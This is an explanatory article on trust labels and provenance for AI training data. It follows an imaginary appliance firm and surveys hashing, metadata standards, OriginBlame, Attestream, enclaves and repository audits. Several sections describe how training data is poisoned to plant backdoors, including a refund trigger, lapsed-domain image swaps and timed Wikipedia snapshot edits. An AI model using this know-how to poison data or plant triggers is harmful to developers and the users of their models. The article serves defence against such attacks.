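# Trust labels for training data, datasets and storage locations in AI pipelines

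## How data reaches a model, and what a trust label says about it

Machine-learning models get their behaviour from training data. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which developers gather from websites, code repositories, commercial archives and the output of other models. Developers write very little of this data themselves, and no person could read it all. A trust label is a recorded statement, attached to data or to the place that holds it, about how far someone may rely on that data for a stated use. It can cover a single record, such as a document or a question with its answer, or a dataset, which people publish or use as one unit. It can also cover a data series (successive releases or a continuing stream under one name) or a storage location, which may be physical (a machine, a building, a country) or logical (a web address, a repository,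 a cloud bucket).

Trust labels are usually based on provenance, the recorded history of who or what produced a piece of data, who held it, and how they changed it. For example, a manual's provenance might show that the manufacturer wrote it in 2021 and a broker sold it in 2026. A trust label such as "suitable for answering warranty questions" adds someone's judgement to that record. Trust labels predate language models. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes formal security models in which each stored object has a label for the credibility of its contents, and access rules depend on the labels.

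An imaginary firm sells household appliances and wants a model to answer its customers' questions. It has a snapshot of the public web, an archive of product manuals and old support conversations bought from a data broker, and a set of customer-service dialogues that another company's model wrote on the firm's instructions. The firm stores the snapshot in one cloud bucket and the archive and dialogues in another, which fewer employees can write to.

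### From collection to post-training

The firm's snapshot comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that crawls the public web and publishes the results for free as a monthly data series. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, or about 355 tebibytes of uncompressed content, fetched between 2 and 18 June. About 479 million of the addresses were new to the crawler, so nearly a quarter of the pages had no earlier capture to compare with. For August, Common Crawl reported 2.14 billion pages. Developers of general-purpose models collect data from a wider range of sources. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a mid-sized language model, lists web crawls, code repositories, PDF documents and synthetic (model-generated) data as the main sources of its 20.7 trillion tokens.

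The firm bought the archive from a broker and has only the broker's word for its earlier history. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems, advises developers to give purchased data extra scrutiny, and adds that ways for suppliers to give credible assurances about their data still need research. The firm knows which model wrote the dialogues and when, but not what data that model learned from. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on data provenance, describes this as a second layer of unknown sources.

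The data is stored next, and stored again at every later step, since each step writes new files. Common Crawl also mirrors its archive to a storage bucket at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The firm's snapshot therefore exists in at least three places, and different people can alter it in each. The firm can check its own copy with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data does. If the publisher has posted a hash, the firm computes its own and compares the two. A digital signature also identifies the signer. In Shirey's account, the signer hashes the data and transforms the result with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the data and whether it has changed since.

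Curation is the selecting, filtering, de-duplicating and rewriting of data before training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the result as a single collection of cleaned, plain-text documents. Most of the raw data is removed. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented each step for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Rules against spam, adult content, non-English text and the like cut that to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages from within documents and left 9.7 billion, about one in twenty-six of the documents crawled.

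These operations also weaken the link between a record and statements about it. Extracting plain text from a web page is enough to break the match with a hash of the page as the crawler fetched it, and the last pass then removed a further 14% of the text. Ettinger and colleagues kept the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies, and that copy may well come from somebody else's site. A classifier also scored web documents for quality, and the best-scoring ones could enter the mixture up to seven times. The model is therefore trained on derived data, meaning data made from other data by filtering, merging, labelling, rewriting or generation with a model, and a statement about the original page does not automatically hold for it.

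Curators can also label records and let others decide which ones to remove. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), a report on open search models, describes such a pipeline for pairs of texts. Every pair gets a flag for structural quality, a hash for spotting duplicates and a score for relevance, and whoever trains on the data sets the thresholds. With the developers' own thresholds, 665 million pairs remained, about 48% of the total. The quality flag and the relevance score serve as trust labels on individual records, though neither indicates where the pair came from.

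In pretraining, the longest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token across the whole mixture. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture held 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. Some developers follow pretraining with a shorter midtraining stage on selected material. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture held about 100 billion tokens, of which some 57.5 billion were in entries that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture for which various open models cleaned the source texts, rewrote them in new styles, solved the tasks and checked the results, so that no one model's quirks would dominate. An original author and several models could all count as the maker of a record in that mixture.

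Post-training then shapes how the model responds. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for good results. The appliance firm follows a similar process on a small scale. It pretrains on the filtered snapshot, continues training on the archive and post-trains on the dialogues. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that once training is over, the model's parameters hold no links back to the data. Before then, the firm has to record whatever it will want to know about the data's origins.

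### Five questions behind one word

When an employee of the firm calls a dataset "trusted", a colleague may take that as an answer to any of five questions. For the firm's three datasets the true answers, some of which the firm does not know, are these:

| | Web snapshot | Purchased archive | Model-written dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made this? | Millions of site owners, most of them unknown to the firm | Manufacturers, support staff and customers, according to the broker | A model the firm chose, on the firm's instructions |
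| Has it changed? | Not since Common Crawl published it | Not since the broker signed it | Not since the model wrote it |
| Is it accurate? | Some pages are, some are not | Mostly, though some manuals are out of date | Several dialogues promise a refund period that the firm does not offer |
| Is it free of malicious content? | Nobody knows | No: someone at the broker added forty conversations before the signing | Yes |
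| May the firm use it? | Some publishers object | Yes, the licence covers training | Only if the model's provider allows training on its output |

The archive is dangerous even though it is unchanged, properly signed and licensed. The forty conversations went in before the broker signed, so the signature covers them too. Adding them was poisoning, which means deliberately placing data in a training set to change the trained model's behaviour. Suppose that in each of the forty, a customer quotes an order number with the same odd ending and the agent immediately grants a full refund. A model trained on them may acquire a backdoor, a behaviour it shows only when a particular trigger (here the odd ending) appears in its input. The firm's own tests would miss the backdoor because they use ordinary order numbers.

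The dialogues have the opposite problem. Their origin is clear and nobody meant any harm, but they contain mistakes that the model will repeat to customers. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns that content credentials alone do not enable anyone to determine whether content is true. These credentials are cryptographically secured metadata about a file's origin and edits.

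The firm may have no right to train on a newspaper article even if the article is genuine, intact, correct and harmless. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archives hold millions of news articles that readers normally have to pay for. Common Crawl's website describes the material as freely available content. PPC Land recounts Reisner's investigation in *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

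Official vocabulary tends to blur these questions, especially through the word "integrity". The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *data integrity* narrowly, as the property of not having been changed without authorisation, which answers only one of the questions. Its entry for plain "integrity" also lists a definition from US law that includes authenticity. The US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, given in a footnote in the guidance from NSA and its partners, is much broader. It is how far people can trust data "due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformance with business rules. For data in transit, it is also the degree to which the data has verifiably not changed unexpectedly. This definition covers origin and alteration, and may cover permission or accuracy, depending on the business rules. Banerjee and Aarne use "training data integrity"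 to mean no unauthorised changes, high quality and no poisoning.

Shirey's glossary separates alteration, origin and accuracy more neatly. It uses "data integrity" for the constancy of data values, "source integrity" for the trustworthiness of the data's sources and handling, and "correctness integrity" for the accuracy of the underlying information. It has no form of integrity that covers the absence of malice or permission to use the data.

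Numerical scores can also mix up trustworthiness and relevance. *Data Provenance*, a guide page from the American research organisation RAND, lists signals that people can use to score how trustworthy a document is. They include citation counts, institutional affiliation, contextual fit and topical match. If the firm added such signals into one number, a forged conversation on exactly the right topic could outscore a genuine manual for an obscure dishwasher. Whoever writes a label has to state what it measures and for what use.

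### The argument for trust labels

Proponents of recording where data came from argue that it makes models safer, meaning less likely to behave in ways that somebody planted or that their developers never intended. Their argument has four premises, and Banerjee and Aarne provide material for each.

1. Small parts of the training data can change a model's behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites work on medical language models, where replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation increased harmful output without consistently affecting benchmark scores. Were this premise false, the firm could rely on ordinary data to drown out the bad.

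2. Inspecting content does not reliably find the harmful parts. Banerjee and Aarne make the point with a calculation. The 250 documents came to roughly 287,000 tokens. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 287,000 tokens past it, an attacker must plant a thousand times as many, about 287 million. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, their estimate for a very large model, that is 0.00029% of the whole. The calculation takes the 250-document figure to hold at that size. They add that attackers can also write text specifically to evade filters. If filters caught everything harmful, developers would have no need of origin records for this purpose.

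3. Records of origin and custody carry information that inspection misses. The forty forged conversations may read exactly like their neighbours. That they all entered the archive on one evening, from one account, is something the firm can learn only from a log. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record source addresses and timestamps for web data and, for synthetic data, which model generated each sample. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI systems, likewise counts the handling of provenance among the techniques that defence against poisoned web data requires.

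4. Developers can make such records reliable and act on them at acceptable cost. Reliability means that an attacker cannot easily forge a record or strip it off. Acting on it means that somebody drops, sets aside or down-weights data because of what the record contains. The agencies behind *AI Data Security* recommend signed, append-only provenance databases. Banerjee and Aarne write that many of the security measures they propose impose "significant productivity taxes", and call for research into versions that developers would find less of a burden.

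The argument that trust labels make models safer relies on premises about labels based on origin and custody. Those premises do not support the same conclusion for a label that records only that the firm has a licence for the archive.

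## Labelling records, datasets and data series

The appliance firm can attach the label "from the broker, licensed for training" to the whole archive or to each manual and conversation in it. If the broker sells a new edition each quarter, the firm can also attach the label to the series so that it covers future editions. A single label for the archive is easy to maintain, but the firm cannot use it to mark the forty forged conversations. Labelling individual records makes this possible, but the firm then needs one entry per record and a way to keep each entry attached when curation rewrites the text.

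### Levels of attachment in existing standards

Statistical agencies have long faced this choice. Many of them exchange figures in a standard called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), first released in 2004. An SDMX dataset consists of observations, which are measured values such as the unemployment rate in one country in one month. Dimensions such as country and month identify each observation. *Attribute*, a glossary page on the standard, describes attributes as additional information not needed to identify a figure. One example is observation status, which marks a figure as normal, estimated, forecast or imputed (filled in by calculation). The information model for version 3.1 (SDMX, 2025) lets the designer of a dataset attach an attribute at one of four levels. The last column gives an equivalent for the appliance firm.

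| Level | When the value changes | Equivalent for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Never within the dataset | "Bought from the broker" |
| One or more dimensions | With the value of those dimensions, such as the country | "This manufacturer's manuals are out of date" |
| Group | With a predefined combination of dimensions | "This call centre had faulty software in March" |
| Observation | With each observation | "A member of staff has read this conversation" |

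An attribute can have only one of these levels, so the designer has to decide in advance where its value may vary. If the firm attached "read by staff" to the archive as a whole, it could not record that staff had skipped some conversations. SDMX also allows an attribute to cover only some of the values in an observation. In training data, this would let the firm mark a customer's question as genuine and leave the agent's answer unmarked.

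The World Wide Web Consortium's *Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT)* (2024), a standard for describing datasets in online catalogues, also covers the level above the dataset. Its third version introduced a class for dataset series, meaning related data that a publisher releases separately, such as a government's annual budgets. Each edition has its own description that points to the series, and the publisher can also link it to the previous edition. The US government's version of the standard, documented in *DCAT-US Schema v3.0 DatasetSeries fields*, works the same way.

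A DCAT series inherits some properties from its members, which W3C calls "upstream inheritance". Typically the series takes the union of the members' values. If one edition covers France and the next covers Spain, the series covers both countries. This works for coverage, but a union of trust labels would be useless because a series with one checked edition and nine unchecked ones would be labelled both "checked" and "unchecked".

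In a catalogue, someone can change a dataset without changing its description. DCAT offers checksums to detect this, but W3C warns that publishers must deliver them separately from the data, since an attacker could otherwise change both together. The Trusted Data Format, which US intelligence agencies use, ties labels to data more closely. A trusted data object holds a payload (the data itself) and any number of metadata objects, and the format supports binding these to the payload cryptographically. Several trusted data objects can form a trusted data collection, which has additional metadata for the group.

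The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *XML Data Encoding Specification for Trusted Data Format* presents the format as a step towards automating decisions about access to intelligence that people now make. OpenTDF, an open version, stores the encrypted payload with a manifest, which contains the information for signing and binding the payload and the assertions about it. Checking the binding exposes a swapped payload, but not a label that was wrong from the start. The firm would also need new labels after every curation step, since the cleaned text is a new payload.

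### Inheritance in both directions

Some labels on the archive apply to every conversation in it. If the broker truthfully states that all of the conversations came from call centres under contract to it, the firm can copy that statement onto each record. A statement about proportions can't be copied onto individual records. Suppose the archive holds 100,000 conversations, and the broker's auditors read 300 at random without finding a forgery. They can then state with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the archive is forged. That label can be accurate even if the archive contains 1,000 forgeries. If it contained only forty, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 89% of the time.

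Reasoning from records to the dataset also fails because a dataset has properties that no single record has, such as completeness. W3C gives the example of a list of bus stops in Genoa, to which a user has attached a warning that it includes only 20,500 of 30,000 stops. Even if every listed stop is in the right place, a route planner built on the list would miss nearly a third of the stops.

Selection can mislead a language model in the same way. If the broker dropped every conversation in which an agent refused a refund, the remaining conversations would all be genuine, but the model would learn that customers always get refunds. Checks on single records can also miss poisoning, because a reviewer who judges documents one at a time cannot see how many others share the same odd phrase.

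Curation can invalidate a dataset label without changing any record. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their best-scoring documents, so a label giving each topic's share of the original collection would no longer describe what the model trained on. A useful dataset label therefore covers how the records were chosen, what was left out and how often each record appears. Origin belongs on the individual records because it can differ between them.

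### Tracing records and tokens with OriginBlame

Labels on records often disappear shortly before training. Developers convert the text to tokens and pack the tokens of many documents into large binary files, and common tools for doing this discard author and source information. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes software that preserves this information. Its motivating case is a contributor who asks for their work to be removed from a dataset, where the developer knows the work is in the dataset but cannot find the records.

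OriginBlame keeps linked lists of authors, sources and training records. Each source, such as a web page, is listed with its authors, licence and year, and each record with its hash and the sources it came from. The developer registers the authors and sources, then adds one function call at the point where the pipeline writes each record. To find a record's authors, the software hashes the record, looks up the hash and follows the links to its sources and their authors. It can also find all the records linked to a given author.

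Packed files have no lines to hash, so OriginBlame records how many tokens each document contributed, in order. Adding up the counts gives each document's position in the file. This "token-level" tracing identifies a range of tokens for each document, but does not attribute single words on a page to different authors.

To withdraw an author's work, the developer sets one flag on the author's entry. Later queries follow the links and treat every record from that author as withdrawn. No one has to edit the records, and clearing the flag reverses the effect. The appliance firm could set aside all forty forged conversations with one flag in the same way if the broker had passed on its upload log and the firm had registered each account as an author.

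Xue tested the software on 219,555 Chinese Wikipedia pages with 482,543 contributors. In a subset of 10,000 records, one contributor had worked on 99. To remove that contributor's work, a developer with only a dataset-level label would have to delete all 10,000 records, about 101 times as many as necessary. For a bot that had edited 7,953 of the records, the ratio was 1.3. The two ratios describe different contributors under the same dataset-level deletion, although Xue's abstract presents them as a before and after. Each record came from a single page, so a label per page would have worked equally well here. Deleting either contributor's records would also delete their co-authors' work.

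Tracking slowed the processing of Wikipedia text by 1.3% to 4.0% with Hugging Face's dataset library and by 2.1% to 19.0% with Datatrove, a tool for processing text at large scale. On Linux kernel source code, the slowdown with Datatrove reached 41.2%, because the files are small and quick to process. Finding all of an author's records took about 80 milliseconds at the largest scale.

Editing a record changes its hash and breaks the link to its sources. OriginBlame can then search for an old record with similar meaning and copy that record's sources to the edited one. Xue tested this on 10,000 records by altering about 10% of the lines, deleting 5% and inserting 5% new ones, and reports a recovery rate of 98.1%. But similarity matching supplied sources for 1,294 lines when Xue had altered only about 1,000, so roughly 300 of the 500 inserted lines must have received the sources of a record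 they resembled. Xue had made the inserted lines by changing characters in copies of existing ones. An attacker could forge a record the same way to give it a trusted origin.

Xue also used the traced records for machine unlearning, adjusting a trained model to weaken the influence of chosen data. One method damaged the model's other knowledge less when it targeted an author's traced records than when it targeted the same number of random ones. Perplexity on the remaining text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 with traced records and to 7.4 or 7.5 with random ones. A second method made the model forget little with either set. Even after the more effective method, the model could reconstruct 50% to 88% of the targeted answers from partial prompts. Xue ran each condition once, on one small model.

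Developers cannot add OriginBlame's records to an existing dataset, and the software relies on the source for authorship information. It also stores only one step of history, from the raw source to the final record. For the firm's archive, that step would lead back to the broker's file but would not show how a conversation had reached the broker.

### Whether trust carries over to the next release

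A label on a finished release describes data that people can inspect, while a label on a series is partly a forecast about the people and procedures that produce it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that even a single release could change after the publisher inspected it and before a user downloaded it, and that a well-run series could preserve an edit that lasted only minutes.

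The first attack exploited image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions. Many publishers distribute lists instead of images because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, so each user has to download the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put a new image at the old address. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets the new image with the original caption, because the dataset links each caption to an address rather than to a specific image.

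Carlini and colleagues looked for lapsed domains in ten such datasets in 2022 and took prices from a registrar in July 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. The 2024 revision of the paper gives two slightly different ranges for the share of each dataset an attacker could have controlled for $1,000: 0.02% to 0.79% in the text, and lower bounds of 0.01% to 0.61% in a table. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

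To test whether so few images mattered, the researchers swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with captions. They swapped 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave 60% of the target pictures the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a variant of the attack, a safety filter flagged 90% of the harmless target pictures as unsafe. The researchers also bought several lapsed domains and logged the requests to them, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

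The second attack targeted Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. English Wikipedia's snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and software copied the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when a new snapshot would reach an article from how long the previous one had taken to reach it. These predictions were mostly right to within about half an hour. A malicious edit made just before the predicted time could enter the snapshot and stay there, even if volunteers removed it from the live page minutes later.

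A malicious edit fails if it comes after the article is copied, or if somebody reverts it before then. Carlini and colleagues used public edit histories to estimate both risks for each article, and chose the timing that gave the highest average chance of success. Without making any edits, they calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. This estimate ignores bans and limits on editing, which would lower it, and allows only one attempt per article, although a real attacker could try again. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

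To counter the first attack, the researchers proposed that publishers add a hash of each image to the list, so that download software can discard any image that has changed. They also added hash checking to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. By the paper's 2024 revision, six datasets had adopted the proposal: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three datasets released after the paper's first version (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but nearly all available download scripts did not check them.

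Hash checking also discards images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Hashes were optional in LAION-400M because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

The researchers suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over a full day, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from a badly timed edit. Their alternative was to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release. Moderators reverted about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the revised paper records no change to the snapshots.

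A hash can show that a download matches one release, but it can't show whether the next release is trustworthy, because the content is supposed to differ. Carlini and colleagues considered this problem harder for Common Crawl than for Wikipedia, because Common Crawl has no trusted earlier copy to check a new page against and no moderators to catch bad edits.

*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) proposes a way to link the releases to one another. It is designed for companies that sell a stream of data, such as daily sensor readings, to customers who keep retraining models on it. For each delivery, the seller adds an entry to a blockchain, a shared log that no single party can rewrite. The entry contains the identities of the seller and customer, a hash of the delivered data, the time, and a pointer to the previous delivery. Both parties sign the entry so that neither can later deny the delivery. Anyone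 with access to the log can follow the pointers back to the first delivery.

Oda designed the log mainly for the seller's benefit. The next delivery goes ahead only if the customer has reported a model made from the previous delivery or still has time to report one. Each customer also receives a slightly different copy, so the seller can trace a leak. For location data, Oda adds random shifts on the order of 55 metres. Because the copies differ, two customers cannot compare hashes to check that they received the same readings. A full round of entries costs about $13 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $0.13 on cheaper networks that run on top of it.

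If nobody has stolen the signing keys, as Oda assumes, the chain shows that delivery 200 followed delivery 199 under the same keys. The chain would stay intact even if a sensor began to fail or the seller began to invent readings.

### A series that changes hands

Suppose the firm has checked all eight editions of the broker's quarterly archive and labelled the series "reliable for support answers". The broker then sells the archive to another company, which keeps the name, web address and licence and publishes a ninth edition.

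In a DCAT catalogue, the ninth edition's description can name the new publisher and point back to the eighth. If the catalogue describes the series by listing the publishers of all its editions together, a user who looks only at the series may see both companies with no date for the change. A permanent identifier does not show the change either. DOIs, a widely used kind, stay the same when responsibility passes to another organisation, which W3C counts as an advantage. OriginBlame would keep returning the broker as the source until someone at the firm registered the new owner. Attestream identifies a stream by the accounts of seller and customer, so a new account would start a new chain and the firm would notice. But if the broker handed over its signing key with the business, the chain would continue without a gap.

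Statisticians have a convention for such breaks. *Dimensions vs Attributes and Time Series Breaks*, a guide to SDMX practice, recommends giving the status code "B" to the observation at which a series breaks. The publisher must then supply a pre-break value for the same observation, or the dataset fails validation. Readers can compare the two values to see how much of a jump comes from the break itself. The archive's new owner could do something similar by announcing the sale and compiling the ninth edition twice, once by the broker's procedure and once by its own. A malicious owner would do neither, and would gain from the old name as the buyer of a lapsed domain does.

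The firm is therefore better off attaching its series label to a named maintainer and procedure, and ending the label when either changes. Its labels on the eight earlier editions remain valid after the sale if it tied them to hashes of the files. So do its labels on single records. If 90,000 of the ninth edition's conversations match hashes from earlier editions, the firm's records of their origin still apply, and it can concentrate on the new conversations. It also has to check which old conversations are missing, because the new owner can change what the model learns just by deleting data.

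## Labelling the places where data is stored

If the appliance firm labels the bucket that holds its archive and dialogues "trusted", every file that anyone puts there acquires the label.

A bucket is a logical location, a name by which people and programs reach the data, and it can correspond to several physical locations. According to Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets*, a bucket sits on the company's global storage by default, and its owner can have copies cached near particular cloud providers and regions. A single address may therefore lead to copies in several countries. Two addresses can also share the same stored bytes, because copying a large file from a repository to a bucket transfers only the hashes of its contents.

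A location label can cover who has write access, whether the location keeps a log of changes, who controls the hardware, and which country's law applies. The first two mostly concern logical locations and the last two physical ones.

### Write access and change logs

Write access matters most for training data because nobody can poison a stored dataset without changing it. A storage service identifies the account behind each request by a password or an access token, a string that a program sends instead of a password, and then looks up what that account may do. Reading and writing are separate permissions, so everyone may be able to read a dataset that only two people can change. For example, a user who copies files into a Hugging Face bucket needs read access to the source and write access to the destination, but neither check covers what is in the files.

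If only six employees can write to the archive's bucket, any change since the archive arrived must have come from one of them, from someone using their credentials, or from someone who runs the storage system. This narrows an investigation and leaves an attacker fewer people to bribe or trick, but it doesn't protect against anything that happened to the archive at the broker.

A single host may keep different records of changes for different kinds of storage. A dataset repository on Hugging Face keeps its full history in Git, a version-control system, and outsiders can propose changes for the owner to accept or reject. Hugging Face's buckets have neither feature, so a new file replaces the old one at the same path, and deletion is permanent. Repository owners can still rewrite their history, which Hugging Face mentions as a way to free up space. Append-only storage prevents such rewriting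 by accepting new entries and refusing requests to overwrite or delete old ones. An intruder could still add forged conversations to such a store, but could not erase the evidence. Whoever administers the store may be able to switch the restriction off.

Hugging Face suggests using a bucket as a workspace and moving the finished dataset to a versioned repository. The repository's history then begins with the finished files. If someone altered forty conversations in the bucket while the firm was cleaning the archive, the repository would show one upload by an authorised employee and no changes since. The label "full change history" would be accurate but would not help anyone find the edit.

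### Who controls the hardware

Someone with physical control of a machine can bypass its permissions, for instance by removing a disk. The usual defence is encryption, which makes the disk unreadable without the key. The hardware or software that encrypts the data and protects the keys is called a cryptographic module, and the US government validates such modules under the FIPS 140 standard. An independent laboratory tests the module and sends its report to a programme at NIST, which decides whether to validate the module.

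These certificates can go out of date. Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, notes that only the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, is open to new validations. Under NIST's timetable, modules certified under the previous version could go into new systems until 21 September 2026, after which their certificates were due to move to a "Historical List". If the firm labelled its bucket "certified encryption" in 2025, it now has to check which version the module was certified under. NIST also publishes a list of modules that laboratories are still testing. A place on that list is not a certificate, because NIST does not yet have a test report or detailed information about the module.

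Encrypted storage protects data only until a program uses it. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, continues the protection during processing. The processor sets aside a region of memory that the machine's operating system and the cloud provider's software cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the hardware also detects tampering with that memory. Nvidia's version extends the enclave to the graphics processors that train models and encrypts the links between them.

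A remote user can check what software an enclave has loaded through remote attestation. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, essentially a hash, of that software. It signs the measurement with a key derived from a secret inside the chip, and the chip's manufacturer certifies that key. The user verifies the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with the expected one. The appliance firm could use this to confirm that a cloud provider was running the approved cleaning program before sending it the archive. But the check doesn't cover the program's input, so the approved program would still clean up the forged conversations and pass them on.

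Enclaves are meant to spare users from having to trust the machine's owner. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that undermined this protection. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that both use a device inserted between a server's memory modules and their slots. Current server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same physical address always produces the same encrypted text. The attacks exploit this to extract secrets, which on Intel's systems can include the key that signs attestation reports. An attacker with that key can forge the reports.

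*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000 and notes that Intel and AMD explicitly exclude active hardware tampering from the attacks their enclaves are meant to withstand. This exclusion is reasonable in a guarded data centre, but a standard attestation report doesn't show that the machine is in one. An operator could run the enclave on a server at home and still obtain a genuine report.

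Both papers propose ways to tie the report to a known operator. Rezabek and colleagues combine the report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Sakurai's method needs no extra component. An organisation signs a certificate containing the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and the user compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. If an attacker presents the organisation's certificate with a report from another machine, the identifiers do not match. In Sakurai's tests on Intel systems, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds, which Sakurai contrasts with the roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds that Rezabek's team reported for obtaining a signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module.

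Either way, the user is trusting an organisation again. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own machines than it could gain. Sakurai does not consider attackers who have physical access to the organisation's machines. If the organisation sold a server and forgot to revoke its certificate, the new owner would pass the check. Guarding the building does not protect every chip either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. The processors use this secret to derive the key that signs their attestation reports.

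Neither proposal establishes which country a machine is in. A certificate can link a processor to a company, but the street address has to come from the company's own records. For ordinary cloud storage, the appliance firm relies on its contract and on the region it selected. The support conversations contain customers' names and addresses, so the law may restrict where the firm can keep them. Caching a copy near a foreign training cluster could break a rule that the original location satisfied. A country label helps determine whether the firm may use the data and which authorities could demand access to it, but it is not evidence that the conversations are genuine.

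### Audits of repositories

Archivists have been trying to certify whole repositories since the 1990s. Many institutions adopted OAIS, a reference model for digital archives, and began to call themselves "OAIS-compliant", though there was no agreement on what compliance required. ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2025) recounts this history and acknowledges that claims of trustworthiness are easy to make but difficult to prove. An American checklist from 2007, *Trustworthy Repositories Audit & Certification* (TRAC), set out criteria that an auditor could check. It became the basis of an international standard, ISO 16363, in 2012. ISO published the second edition in March 2025.

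The standard originated in CCSDS, a committee of space agencies, which offers the text free of charge as *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2024). Its three groups of requirements cover the organisation, its handling of digital objects, and its infrastructure and security. Auditors look for documents and logs that show, for instance, who would take over the collection if the repository closed and what rights its depositors have granted. They judge what needs improvement rather than simply passing or failing the repository, which has to undergo regular audits to keep its status.

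These requirements are meant to ensure reliable long-term access, and the two that seem relevant to poisoned data would not necessarily catch it. A repository must verify the identity of the producer of all its material, and it must check each deposit for completeness and correctness. But CCSDS allows "correctness" to mean only that files are valid in their stated format, such as TIFF. It also counts an automated harvesting process as a producer, so a repository of web pages could meet the identity requirement by confirming that its own crawler had delivered them, even if nobody knew who wrote them.

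CCSDS acknowledges that web harvesters cannot impose conditions on the people who write web pages. It suggests that harvesters preserve technical details of each download and record why they captured a site, which would at least give later users something to investigate. A certified repository could confirm that the broker had deposited the archive, find every file valid, preserve the forty forged conversations for decades, and still deserve its certificate.

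### Finding data by address or by hash

An address identifies a place whose contents can change, while a hash identifies the contents themselves. A path to the latest edition of the archive may lead to different files next month, but the hash of the eighth edition will always identify that edition. Some storage systems let users request data by its hash, and any machine with a copy can supply it. Many combine the two methods. Files in Hugging Face's buckets have ordinary paths, but according to Hugging Face's *Buckets*, the underlying storage uses hashes of the contents to avoid keeping duplicates.

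This suggests that labelling locations is unnecessary, and that the firm could ignore who runs a server and who can write to it. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. When a download matches the hash of the edition the firm checked, it doesn't matter whether it came from the broker, a mirror or the new owner of a lapsed domain.

The argument works for finished data, and only for changes made after someone computed the hash. The broker's hash already covers the forty conversations, so checking it would not reveal them. The firm also needs a copy of the hash that no attacker could have replaced, so hashing reduces the storage it has to trust from many terabytes to a short list of hashes.

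During curation, the firm has no correct hash to check files against in advance, because each step produces new files. It can hash the output when a step finishes, but that hash will include any edit an intruder made before then. The firm therefore depends on limits on write access and on logs to protect the workspace. A hash also cannot keep data secret, restore a deleted file, or show which country the data is stored in.

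Suppose the firm moves the archive, including the forged conversations, to a vault with append-only storage, certified encryption, two authorised writers and a certified operator. Everything on the location label is true, and the archive's hash matches the broker's. A model trained on the archive may still acquire the backdoor. The vault may even help the attacker, because it preserves the forgeries exactly and reviewers may look less closely at data stored in a location with a good label.

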